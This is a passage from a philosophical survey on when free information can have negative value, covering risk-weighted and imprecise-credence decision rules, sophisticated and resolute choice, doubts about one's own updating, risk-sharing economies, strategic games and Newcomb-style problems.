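Risk-weighted agents need a different measure of accuracy. If Rhoda used the common one, she would often think that some other credence had better prospects of accuracy than her own. Campbell-Moore and Salow require a measure that never has this result. For r(p) = p², dividing the common measure by the larger of x and 1 − x meets this requirement.

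Suppose Rhoda's credence in X is 0.65, and a test is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. The risk-weighted accuracy of staying at 0.65 is −0.455 and that of taking the test is −0.470, so she does better not to take it. The explanation is similar to Buchak's, in that the test may point the wrong way and Rhoda gives that possibility extra weight. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that some such case exists for every differentiable r with r(p) < p whenever 0 < p < 1, whichever suitable measure of accuracy the agent uses. Even weak evidence can do harm here, whereas in a practical choice evidence can do harm only if it is strong enough to change what the agent does.

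One could object that attitudes to risk have no place in judging how well someone pursues the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that practical and epistemic advice should agree for someone who cares only about accuracy, and that this requires the same attitude to risk in both. An awkward consequence of their argument is that the measure of accuracy itself depends on the agent's attitude to risk. They also allow that if an epistemic standard may use any reasonable attitude to risk, gathering evidence is always permissible, because risk neutrality is surely reasonable. They leave open whether to give up Buchak's theory or to accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically rational.

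### Imprecise credences and dilation

Wakker's argument assumes an agent who can compare any two options, as Sobel (1989) notes when describing its formal set-up in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*. Agents with imprecise credences may be unable to do this. Suppose a stranger has filled a jar with black and white marbles in unknown proportions and is about to draw one. Any exact credence that it will be black may seem arbitrary. Many philosophers represent this state of mind by a set of probability functions, here one for each possible proportion of black marbles. When the agent learns something, it conditionalizes every function in the set.

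Good's theorem can then fail. An agent without information declines the coin bet at $6 and $10 anyway, so this example uses a better bet on a fair coin, which wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $2 = $0.50. Someone has tossed the coin and drawn a marble from the jar. A friend offers to say whether the results "match", meaning either heads and black or tails and white.

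Let c be the proportion of black marbles. The probability of a match is 0.5 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c), which is 0.5 whatever c is. Given a match, the probability of heads is 0.5 × c divided by 0.5, which is c. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − c. But the agent has no idea what c is, so whichever answer it hears, its credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation.

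Under a rule known as gamma-maximin, an agent chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. After either answer, the bet's expected value ranges from −$2 to $3 and declining is worth $0, so the agent declines. Without the answer, the agent would take the bet, which is worth $0.50 by every probability function in its set. Since the agent can foresee this, the rule implies that it should pay any amount less than $0.50 to keep the friend quiet, even though the friend's answer is true and free.

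The answer would be useful if the friend also revealed the colour of the marble. The agent could then work out how the coin had landed and bet only on heads. That plan is worth $1.50, so learning both facts is worth $1, while learning the answer alone is worth −$0.50.

Gamma-maximin has the same effect in an older case from Daniel Ellsberg, which Pettigrew discusses. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet that pays £1 million if a ball drawn from it is black or yellow, which has a known two in three chance of winning, to one that pays the same if the ball is red or yellow. Suppose the agent can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, red has a probability of at least 1/3 and black may have a probability of zero, so the agent will choose the bet on red or yellow. Before the agent learns the answer, this plan's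 chance of winning may be as low as one in three. If pounds measure utility, the agent should pay up to a third of a million pounds not to be told. Only one of the two answers makes the agent's credences less precise, so the harm doesn't require every answer to do so.

### Bradley and Steele's conflict

Bradley and Steele present the problem as a conflict between three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise beliefs are not irrational, and every plausible decision theory for agents with imprecise beliefs permits paying to avoid free evidence. At least one of these claims must be false, and they examine whether the third is true of rules other than gamma-maximin.

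The most permissive rule considered is the non-dominated-set rule, which forbids an act only if some other available act has a higher expected utility according to every probability function in the agent's set. Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility is slightly stricter. It permits an act only if the act maximizes expected utility according to at least one function in the set. Both rules permit the agent to take or decline the bet after hearing the friend's answer, so the agent can't predict which it will do.

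To work out whether such an agent should choose to hear the answer, Bradley and Steele treat its probability functions as members of a committee. Their example uses two urns, but the jar works just as well. Mrs Black is sure that all the marbles are black, and Mr White is sure that they are all white. Each has exact credences, so by Good's theorem each would welcome the answer if they alone were going to use it. It does not follow that the committee should vote unanimously to hear it.

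That reasoning does not account for who will make the next decision. Mrs Black wants to bet after a match and decline after a mismatch, Mr White wants the reverse, and neither can control what the committee does. By Mrs Black's credences, hearing the answer has an expected value of $1.50 if the committee then does as she wishes, −$1 if it does as Mr White wishes, $0.50 if it always bets, and $0 if it always declines. Not hearing the answer is worth $0.50, which lies inside this range, so neither choice dominates the other. The committee may either listen or pay not to listen.

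Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never *requires* an agent to avoid free evidence. After each possible answer, the acts the committee permits include every member's preferred act. The range of values a member assigns to learning therefore includes the value of learning and then choosing the act alone, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not learning. Since the value of not learning can never exceed the entire range, learning is always permissible. They extend the result to E-admissibility.

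Bradley and Steele don't think any rule for imprecise beliefs could always forbid paying to avoid free evidence. Someone who gives up expected utility has to drop either independence or the requirement that an agent can rank all its options. Gamma-maximin ranks all options but violates independence, so it faces Wakker's problem. The non-dominated-set rule gives up the complete ranking instead, and permits the payment without ever requiring it. Bradley and Steele therefore weaken their first claim, and hold that a decision theory may permit paying to avoid free evidence but must never require it.

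They reject an easier solution, which is to call evidence free only if an agent following the theory would not pay to avoid it. No theory could then fail the test. They also keep the updating rule, because they don't regard dilation as a good reason to replace it.

Gamma-maximin is defective by the criterion, but the non-dominated-set rule is not. That rule still gives broad permission to avoid information. With the jar, it allows the committee to pay $1.40 to avoid the answer and then take a bet worth $0.50. Every member agrees that this leaves them with an expected loss of $0.90, but Mrs Black fears that hearing the answer could cost $1. Bradley and Steele remark that a sensible person would simply ignore unhelpful evidence, which is a reason against permitting the payment as well as against requiring it.

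### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Both Rhoda and the agent with the jar avoid information because they foresee a later choice that they now think is bad. Whether they have to treat that choice as settled depends on how agents should plan. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as settled. A resolute agent picks the best plan and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else.

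The difference shows if the witness offers Rhoda 50 cents to listen.

| How Rhoda plans | What she does | Value as judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Naively | Listens, intending to decline the bet, but takes it after "heads" | −$0.44 |
| With sophistication | Refuses to listen | $0 |
| Resolutely | Listens, then declines the bet whatever she hears | $0.50 |

Rachael Briggs has used a case of this kind against Buchak's theory. Sophisticated Rhoda turns down free money, although she could take it, listen and decline the bet, and each step is open to her when she comes to it. Buchak answers that Rhoda can't choose the whole sequence at any one time. If her earlier and later selves are like two people, neither of whom can choose for the other, each is doing the best she can. Two sensible people can end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together, which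 is unfortunate but not irrational. If an agent is instead a single person who acts over time, she should choose resolutely and take the 50 cents. Buchak doesn't decide between these pictures, but thinks the second may be the better choice for anyone convinced that a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack.

Bradley and Steele defend sophisticated choice because it only requires an agent to consider relevant facts about what it will do. On this view, the committee cannot decide today how it will vote tomorrow. A resolute committee could, and it would adopt the plan of betting regardless of what the friend says. That plan is worth exactly $0.50 by every member's credences, so the answer would no longer have a negative value.

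Ye extends this remedy to choices between two sources of evidence, with the same argument that showed an informed policy to be at least as good as an uninformed one. An agent with a forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate one whose forecast is right 80% of the time by sometimes acting against it at random, so a resolute agent never has reason to prefer the worse forecast. Sophisticated Rhoda, by contrast, would pay up to 94 cents to replace a witness who is right 80% of the time with one who is right 75% of the time.

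Resoluteness here, like choosing a policy in advance in the problems with predictors, requires the agent to make choices that look worse to it at the time. After hearing "heads", Rhoda must turn down a bet that she now values at 24 cents. The agent with the jar must accept a bet that now looks as bad, by its own rule, as a certain loss of $2. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that resolute choice rescues the value of evidence "somewhat trivially". In these two cases the agent listens and then does what it would have done without listening, so the information has zero value.

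## When the agent or the situation is the reason to avoid information

Rhoda and the agent with the jar avoid information because they do not simply maximise expected utility with exact credences. But agents who do can also have good reason to pay to avoid information, even when no predictor is involved, and EDT, CDT and FDT may then all recommend paying. Such a case would count against every theory under the criterion, which suggests that the problem lies with the agent or the situation.

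### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Khan's prisoner, with the worm in his brain, was certain that he would not. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) considers agents who think they will probably update correctly but might not.

Take the coin bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability e that it will respond to the witness backwards, taking the bet when she says "tails" and declining when she says "heads". Responding correctly is worth $1.40 and responding backwards is worth −$3.40, so her report is worth

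(1 − e) × $1.40 − e × $3.40 = $1.40 − $4.80e

This is negative once e exceeds about 0.29. An agent who thinks the two responses equally likely should pay up to $1 to avoid hearing her.

The doubt has to be this large because the report is so useful to an agent who responds correctly. In one of Neth's examples the information is useless, so any doubt is enough. Ann knows that someone will flip a fair coin twice. She can bet on either side for the second flip, winning $1 or losing $2, or not bet at all. Learning how the first flip landed can't help her, because the flips are independent. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the coin will land the other way next time, and make a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Learning the first result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars.

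In a second example the coin may be biased, so seeing heads once should raise Ann's credence in heads on the next flip to 2/3. If she responds correctly, she makes an even-money bet of $1 that is worth about 33 cents. If she overreacts, she makes a bet that wins $2 or loses $10 and is worth −$2. Seeing the first flip then has a negative value if the probability of overreacting is above 1/7. (Neth supposes that she would become 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.)

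Neth proves that for any agent that gives some positive probability to failing to conditionalize, there is a decision in which free information has negative value. The proof constructs a bet whose break-even point lies between the credence the agent ought to have and the one it might have instead. Suppose the agent's credence in heads should be 0.2 after the witness says "tails", but the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will be 0.3. Someone offers it a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and is void unless she says "tails". The break-even point is 0.25, so the agent will take the bet only if it has made the mistake, at an expected loss of 20 cents. The chance that she says "tails" is 0.5, so her report is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × −$0.20, or −$0.001. The theorem applies to every agent with any such doubt, but a small doubt justifies paying only a small amount to avoid information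 unless the stakes are high.

The theorem assumes that the agent's mistakes are not systematically connected to which act is in fact best. This excludes an agent with unexplained but accurate hunches, who might do better by departing from conditionalization. Under the same assumption, Neth proves that doubts about updating can never make information more valuable.

Neth argues that a rational agent should have some doubt about whether it will conditionalize, because this is an empirical question. A stroke could prevent it, and psychologists have found that people often ignore prior probabilities. An agent that gave such failures a credence of zero could never come to suspect them by conditionalizing, even after learning that it had just taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Subjective Bayesians, who accept no constraints on credences beyond the axioms of probability, may not find this persuasive,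 but those axioms don't require an agent to be certain of its future rationality either. If all of Ann's friends have committed the gambler's fallacy and she thinks she is like them, she has reason to avoid the first result even if she would have handled it perfectly.

Neth thinks this explains some ordinary behaviour. Teachers grade essays without seeing the names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier A. Investors avoid checking their shares daily because they might react to small fluctuations. A patient may decline a blood test because a harmless rise within the normal range could lead to needless further tests. Neth admits that other explanations are possible, but it is plausible in each case that people fear overweighting the evidence. The same doubts can apply to AI systems, since any physical agent can malfunction. Neth also mentions that a 2017 model by Dylan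 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, intended to ensure that AI agents always defer to humans, relies on information never having negative value.

The information in all these cases can be free in the sense the criterion requires, so EDT and CDT would both be defective by the criterion, strictly applied. FDT would be too if the agent doubted that it would carry out its policy. Neth concludes that rationality sometimes requires refusing free information. He also says that the usual objection to rivals of expected utility theory "loses much of its dialectical force", because expected utility theory recommends refusals too. He is right about the simplest form of the objection. But a critic can still object to Rhoda's refusing to hear the witness even though she is certain that she will conditionalize.

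### Early news and insurance

An agent that trusts its own reasoning can still lose by learning something if other people react. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found that risk-averse traders would pay an outsider to wait until they had traded before announcing what was going to happen.

Two farmers can illustrate his point. The hill farm does well in wet years and the valley farm does well in dry ones, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Whichever farm does well harvests 49 sacks of corn, and the other harvests 1. Suppose the utility of a harvest is its square root, a concave function, so that each extra sack matters less to a farmer the more he already has. A farmer who keeps his own harvest gets a utility of 7 or 1, for an average of 4. If the two agree beforehand to split the total, each is certain to get 25 sacks, for a utility of 5.

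Now suppose someone announces the coming weather before the farmers have made the agreement. The farmer who will have the good harvest no longer wants to share it. Both are back to an expected utility of 4, so the announcement has a value of −1 to each. Each would give up as many as nine of his 25 sacks to prevent it, since the remaining 16 have a utility of 4.

If the farmers have made a binding agreement before the announcement, the announcement has zero value. Hirshleifer also allows that news may improve production enough to make up for the lost insurance. If a farmer warned of a bad year could plant a hardier crop and harvest 16 sacks instead of 1, his expected utility after the announcement would be 5.5, and he would welcome it. *The Two Faces of Information* models a whole economy in which public news helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another.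 In this model, even free and precise news is undesirable where mutual insurance is the better protection.

Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in economies whose total demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns everything. That person, however, would be indifferent to the information. Someone who owned both farms would harvest 50 sacks in any year, so they would see no harm in the announcement.

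Any decision theory that lets the farmers value insurance will recommend the payment, so it would be a mistake to hold the payment against their theory. The announcement is true and costs nothing, but it isn't free information as defined here, because it removes the option of sharing the risk.

### Knowing, and being known to know

Hirshleifer contrasts public news with private news, which can be very profitable. Suppose only the hill farmer learns the weather, and the valley farmer doesn't suspect that he knows. The hill farmer will agree to share harvests only if his own will be bad. His expected utility rises to 6, and the valley farmer's falls to 3.

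But if the valley farmer knows that his neighbour has seen a forecast, he will infer from an offer to share that his own harvest will be good. He will turn the offer down, and both farmers will be back to 4.

| What the hill farmer learns beforehand | His expected utility | The valley farmer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The weather, in secret | 6 | 3 |
| The weather, and his neighbour knows he has learned it | 4 | 4 |

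Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* describes a game with the same pattern, in which a player gets 2 if uninformed, 1 if openly informed and 3 if secretly informed. Suppose a manager can run a safe project or one of two risky ones. Only one of the risky projects will succeed, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A partner decides whether to invest before finding out which project the manager has picked. The following payoffs, with the partner's first, give Liu's results.

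| | Safe project | Risky project that succeeds | Risky project that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner invests | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Partner stays out | 1, 0.7 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A manager who doesn't know which risky project will succeed prefers the safe one, whatever the partner does. The partner therefore invests, and each gets 2. A manager who does know prefers the successful risky project. If the partner knows that the manager is informed, the partner stays out and each gets 1. If the partner wrongly believes that the manager is uninformed, the partner invests and the manager gets 3.

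Liu attributes the negative value to a dependence between the manager's choice to be informed and the partner's action. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* gives a similar explanation, that learning something about nature may change how one's competitors behave, which Good's theorem doesn't allow for.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of describing such cases, which compares two separate games, one with an informed player and one without. Neyman instead puts both situations in a single larger game and proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

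In the manager's case, let x be the partner's credence that the manager is informed. If x is below 0.5, the partner invests, and the manager gets 3 if informed and 2 if not. If x is above 0.5, the partner stays out, and the manager gets 1 if informed and 0.7 if not. So for any fixed x, the manager does better to be informed. The manager's payoff drops from 2 to 1 because the partner's credence rises.

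An outsider can exploit such reactions. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) studies a "maven" who takes no part in a game but has information that matters to the players, and works out which outcomes the maven can bring about by sharing it. An outsider who knew which project would succeed could leave the manager and the partner each worse off by 1 by openly telling the manager, so each would pay up to 1 to keep the outsider silent.

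How often more information harms a player depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, prove that everyone benefits from more information if, once the players have it, a single outcome is best for all of them. If no such outcome exists, there is a game with the same feasible payoffs in which some player prefers less information. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, conclude more broadly that in almost any game, some small change will give a player more information but leave that player worse off, unless the changes considered are restricted in advance.

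A player can also earn less than another player who knows less, without having any reason to avoid information. In an example from Awaya and Krishna's *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (2020), two players decide whether to invest, and investing alone pays less than investing together. One player knows exactly how good the investment is, and the other has only a rough signal. When the investment is middling, the informed player invests without knowing whether the other will, and sometimes invests alone. The other invests only after a good signal, when she can be sure the informed player will invest too, so she earns more on average. Awaya and Krishna stress that this compares two players' payoffs and doesn't show whether the informed player would be better off knowing less.

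### Wanting to know, and not wanting to

People don't always avoid information that will cost them money. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan (2008) recruited 124 people at the University of California, Berkeley, 87% of whom stayed for an auction experiment. In each of ten rounds, two bidders competed for a piece of art. The higher bidder won it and earned the value the experimenters had assigned them, minus their bid. Under one set of rules, both bidders saw both values, and under the other, each saw only their own. If both bidders know that the art is worth $55 to each of them, they should both bid $55, and the winner will gain nothing. If neither knows the other's value, each can bid less and hope for a profit.

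The participants earned more without the shared information, but about half preferred to see both values. Before the auction, they said which rules they preferred and how much the difference was worth to them, up to $10. They paid that amount if they happened to get their preferred rules and received it otherwise. An earlier version with 246 students in Durban gave very similar results.

Some participants may have misjudged how their rivals would bid. But Jamison and Karlan also tested the participants with Ellsberg's urns, and those who preferred known odds were more likely to want the extra information. This suggests that some people like being informed for its own sake, regardless of how it affects their earnings.

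Others dislike information. Samson describes people who never return to a clinic for their test results, and others who ignore unwelcome facts or interpret them in a biased way. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, in a review that Samson summarises, attribute much of this avoidance to a wish to reduce anxiety, avoid regret or stay optimistic. They add that avoidance can be strategic, as when an athlete avoids information about competitors. The economist Joshua Tasoff took a stricter view on the radio programme Hidden Brain (2020), saying, "A person should never avoid information, because information can never hurt a decision." Even if information never hurts a decision, it can hurt a person in other ways.

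Suppose a patient has a credence of 0.1 that she has a disease. If she has it, she will lose 50 units of utility if doctors find it late, and 20 if they find it now and treat it. A free test would reveal whether she has it. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 without the test and 0.1 × 20 = 2 with it, so the test is worth 3. Now suppose that she also loses 40 units to dread if she is certain that she is ill.

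Whether dread makes the test less attractive depends on how dread grows with her credence p. The test has a 10% chance of raising p to 1 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0, so her average dread after the test is 4.

| Dread at credence p | Dread without the test | Average dread after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 40p | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 40p² | 0.4 | 4 | −0.6 |
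| 40√p | 12.6 | 4 | 11.6 |

If her dread is proportional to her credence, the risk of bad news exactly balances the chance of relief. She should avoid the test only if she can live fairly calmly with a 10% risk but not with certainty, as in the third row. In the last row, she already dreads a small risk intensely, so she would pay for the test even if there were no treatment.

A patient of the third kind can follow any of the theories compared here and still pay to avoid the result. This doesn't show that her theory is defective, because the test changes her payoffs and so isn't free for her.

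This explanation is easy to abuse, since one could excuse any refusal of information by inventing a dread. But if the patient dreads knowing the result, she should also avoid it when she has no decision left to make. Ann is worried only about what she might do with the information, so she would have no reason to avoid the first coin flip after placing her bet.

### Tracing the cause of a payment

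One can test for each of these causes by changing one assumption and seeing whether the agent would still avoid the information. If the agent in the coin bet were certain to update correctly, the witness's report would be worth $1.40 again, however much doubt the agent had before. The hill farmer and the manager would each gain 1 if they learned in secret. If the patient cared only about her health, she would take the test.

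Some of the agents discussed earlier would pay to avoid information even when they update reliably, nobody reacts to what they learn, and they care only about money. Rhoda meets all three conditions and would still pay up to 94 cents to avoid the witness. Liu finds that secrecy doesn't help players who follow gamma-maximin either, because learning can still make their credences less precise. Reliable updating makes no difference to the homeowner in XOR Blackmail or to the buyer who avoids learning about the Adversarial Offer, since both already expect to reason as their theories require.

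Secrecy does change the value of the friend's offer in Yudkowsky's case against CDT. Suppose the predictor doesn't know that the friend will speak, and so expects the agent to take only box B. With probability 0.9 the agent hears that the predictor moves first, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Listening is then worth $900 instead of −$899,100. The agent in the original story pays to influence the predictor, as the farmers pay to keep their agreement possible.

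The same test gives a misleading result in Optional Newcomb. If the predictor had not foreseen that the agent would look, she would probably have filled box B, and an agent who follows EDT would gain $1,000 by looking. So here too, the agent would not pay to avoid the information if looking were secret. But the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and nothing the agent learns can make her change it. A payment to avoid information can be excused as a response to other people only if they can still react.

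## Whether avoiding information shows a defect in a theory

Some agents pay to avoid information simply because their decision theory recommends it. People who count this against a theory usually start from the premise that an agent can always ignore what it learns.

### Ignoring what one has learned

The argument runs as follows.

1. After learning a free fact, an agent can still do whatever it would have done without it.
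2. So learning the fact can't leave the agent worse off.
3. A theory that recommends paying to avoid something harmless is defective.
4. So a theory that recommends paying to avoid free facts is defective.

Savage relied on the same thought in 1954 when he wrote that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Wheeler quotes this in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, alongside a similar remark by the game theorist Martin Osborne. Osborne limits his remark to people deciding alone, because players in a game may react to what others know. Wheeler thinks even this limited claim is false, since learning can make an agent's credences less precise.

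The fact that an agent keeps its options after looking doesn't show that looking is harmless. In Optional Newcomb, an agent who has seen a full box can still take only that box, but a follower of EDT who has looked will take both. The argument needs an agent who would actually ignore the information whenever that was better.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that reasoners should use all the evidence they have, and Good believed that his theorem supported this principle. Bradley and Steele object that Good confused using the evidence one has with seeking more. The difference matters in Optional Newcomb, where looking is harmless only if the agent then acts as if it hadn't looked. Anyone who recommends this is recommending something like FDT, under which an agent keeps to the best policy whatever it sees. Someone who thinks that agents should always act on everything they know therefore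 can't use the argument that avoiding information shows a defect in a theory.

### Trusting one's later choices

Another argument is that an agent following a correct theory has no reason to pay to avoid information. An agent that pays expects to choose badly once it is informed. But its later self will have the same aims, follow the same theory and know more, so if the theory is correct, that self will choose well.

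Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly complains that EDT is not "self-recommending". A follower of EDT who was going to see into box B would, if it could, make itself follow a rule of one-boxing whatever it saw, which Wells calls "the insane theory". He accepts that people may sensibly distrust their later selves if they expect to become irrational, forget things or acquire new values, but none of this happens in Optional Newcomb.

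Isaacs and Levinstein explain the payment in Optional Newcomb as the right response to a later self one can't control. They think it is less of a problem for EDT than the payment in Torture, which doesn't restrain anyone. This is a good defence of the payment, but not of EDT. If the later choice is bad, EDT is at fault for recommending it, and if it is good, the agent is paying to prevent a good choice.

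A defender of EDT can answer the argument from trust only by denying that the earlier and later selves must agree. Ahmed and Salow describe a view on which standards of rationality apply only to a person at a single time. They compare the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If both confess, both end up worse off than if neither had, although neither chose irrationally. On this view, the same can happen between one person's earlier and later selves. The argument therefore persuades only people who think that a person's choices over time should fit together.

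A theory can also recommend itself without being any good. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always chooses the option that comes first alphabetically. If it had to choose between alphabetical, causal and evidential decision theory, it would choose alphabetical decision theory.

### Charging for silence

Someone who has information can make money from an agent who doesn't want to hear it. In an example from Ahmed and Salow, a bookie offers a person with Allais's preferences the chance to pay $1 to choose between two gambles without first hearing some news. The person pays, then picks a gamble they could have had for free by hearing the news and choosing it anyway.

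The bookie can also charge more than once. Suppose the witness asks Rhoda, the risk-avoiding agent, for 50 cents to keep quiet about the coin. Rhoda pays, since hearing the report is worth −94 cents to her. The witness then asks for another 50 cents. Rhoda can't recover the first payment and still wants to avoid the report just as much, so she pays again. She has now paid $1, more than the 94 cents she would have given at the start to avoid the report, and the witness can keep asking for more.

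Rhoda could end this by declining the bet at once, after which the report can't hurt her. Ahmed and Salow mention two other replies, without endorsing either. One is that real bookies don't know people's preferences this well, and people would avoid any who did. The other is that the free gamble was never really available, because the person knew they would pick the other one after listening.

Whether repeated payments show a fault in the agent also depends on what the agent is paying to avoid. A noisy neighbour could charge a light sleeper for quiet every night, but that would not show that wanting quiet is irrational. Repeated payments to avoid information show a fault only if the information is harmless, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

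### Theories that fail and theories that pass

The criterion may rule out too many theories. EDT fails it in Optional Newcomb, and CDT fails it in Maher's problem, where listening is evidence of a state it doesn't cause. Buchak's theory and gamma-maximin fail it in a case with an ordinary coin. If Neth is right, every theory fails it for agents who doubt that they will update rationally.

Arntzenius meant his baseball bets as a case against EDT, but Wells argues that they also count against CDT. Arntzenius assumed that Mary, if she followed CDT, would ignore the perfect predictor's announcements and always bet on the Yankees. But suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose. The more confident she is that she will bet on the Yankees, the more confident she must be that they will lose, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. She therefore can't count on betting on the Yankees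 every time. Wells concludes that she would pay a small fee beforehand to silence the predictor, as a follower of EDT would.

Wells also accepts Meacham's principle that a consequence doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory can avoid it without letting agents bind themselves. The principle applies to Neth's cases but not to the others, because in each of those some theory avoids the payment. But avoiding it may have a drawback, as when followers of FDT leave behind money that they can see.

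An agent can meet the criterion without using information. Nothing the alphabetical agent learns can change the order of its options, so free information is worth zero to it. It would choose "look" over "pay", and it would choose "avoid" over "look" only because of the spelling. In the original coin bet, it would choose "decline" over "take" whatever the witness said, and so miss the $1.40 that her report is worth to an expected utility maximiser. Meeting the criterion is therefore weak evidence in a theory's favour. One could also require useful information to have a positive value, but working out which information is useful requires a decision theory.

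### Whose expectation counts

The value of information is the difference between two expected utilities, which EDT and CDT calculate differently. In Maher's problem, hearing the witness is worth $4.40 under EDT and −$2 under CDT. The criterion evaluates each theory by its own figures, which seems fair because doing so doesn't require assuming that a rival is correct.

However, a theory that recommends paying to avoid information is not making a mistake by its own calculations. Under EDT, paying $1 in Optional Newcomb raises the agent's expected gain from $11,000 to $989,999. A critic has to use another standard to call this a mistake. By CDT's standard the payment achieves nothing, but someone who already accepts CDT does not need a criterion about the value of information to reject EDT.

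A critic could appeal directly to the conviction that it is never worth paying to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele note that Ayer expected any good account of scientific method to advise scientists to pursue free evidence, and few people would disagree in the case of experiments. But Ahmed and Salow doubt that this conviction is a neutral starting point for judging theories of choice under risk, because anyone who shares Buchak's worry about misleading evidence will reject it.

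Ahmed and Salow add that expected utility theory also has strange consequences. Someone might value each extra dollar less than the last, and always decline an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The theory implies that this person should also decline an even chance of winning any sum, however large, or losing $1,000.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky would rather judge theories by what happens to the agents who follow them. To do this, he has to exclude problems like his alphabetical box, where a superintelligence punishes a parent for thinking about consequences. He calls a problem fair if doing worse in it than other agents shows a lack of rationality. The agent must do worse consistently, not just through bad luck, and must be able to foresee this.

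These conditions are not enough, as he shows with an imaginary gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone with the gene who chews gum will foreseeably do much worse than most people who don't chew gum, but has still made the right choice.

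Yudkowsky therefore counts a problem as fair only if it is decision-determined, meaning that all agents who make, or would make, the same decision get the same payoff, however they reach it. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem breaks this rule because the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin. The usual version and Optional Newcomb both satisfy it.

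A causal theorist can answer, with Gibbard and Harper, that a predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky replies that a predictor with a grudge against a theory would leave box B empty for its followers whatever they chose, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't care why someone leaves the $1,000 behind. He adds that people also act on predictions of each other's choices in ordinary life. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue a stranger and wants $100 in return. The driver needs to guess whether the stranger will pay, but doesn't care how the stranger decides.

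Wells gives the causal theorist a better answer. In his Bluecomb problem, an observer puts the million in box B for people who seem to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only box B and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but Green made the better choices and could not have got more. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan and fills box B for people with a certain neural property. Most two-boxers lack the property, so, like Green, they never had a chance at the million.

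The two problems differ under Yudkowsky's condition. If Green took only box B, it would usually be empty, so the same decision pays Blue and Green differently. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes only box B will probably find it full. Wells thinks this difference is irrelevant, because in both problems some people have better opportunities than others before they choose. His stricter standard of fairness rules out any argument based on how much people win in Optional Newcomb.

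In *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions whether causal theorists can appeal to opportunities at all. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of their own accord while someone else stands ready to make them do it if they waver. Advocates of these cases say the person therefore has no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't excuse two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get more than $1,000.

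### Abby and the extra option

Yudkowsky also tries to convince causal theorists by means of a principle they might accept. He imagines Abby, who chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options. She then picks whichever comes first in the alphabet, and to her this feels like the only reasonable choice. Suppose that she can have one of these lotteries:

- a fifty percent chance of $1,000
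- a ninety percent chance of $10,000
- an eight percent chance of $100

She picks the ninety percent chance, which is worth $9,000 on average. If someone adds a ten percent chance of $10, she switches to the eight percent chance, which is worth only $8, because "eight" now comes first. Adding an option she didn't want lowers her expected winnings by $8,992.

Abby can discover her own fault. She believes that an extra option should never leave an agent worse off, since a sensible agent can decline it. When she compares her present way of choosing with a corrected one, she has only two options, so the fault doesn't affect her judgement. Yudkowsky thinks that followers of CDT are in a similar position. Before the predictor makes her forecast, they can see that they would do better if unable to take both boxes.

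A causal theorist can accept the principle and deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent loses an option before the prediction, the prediction changes too, and the agent benefits from the resulting change in box B. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, a follower of CDT would pay nothing to lose the option of taking both boxes. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't work for the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer pays 20 cents to lose an option after the seller has already filled the boxes.

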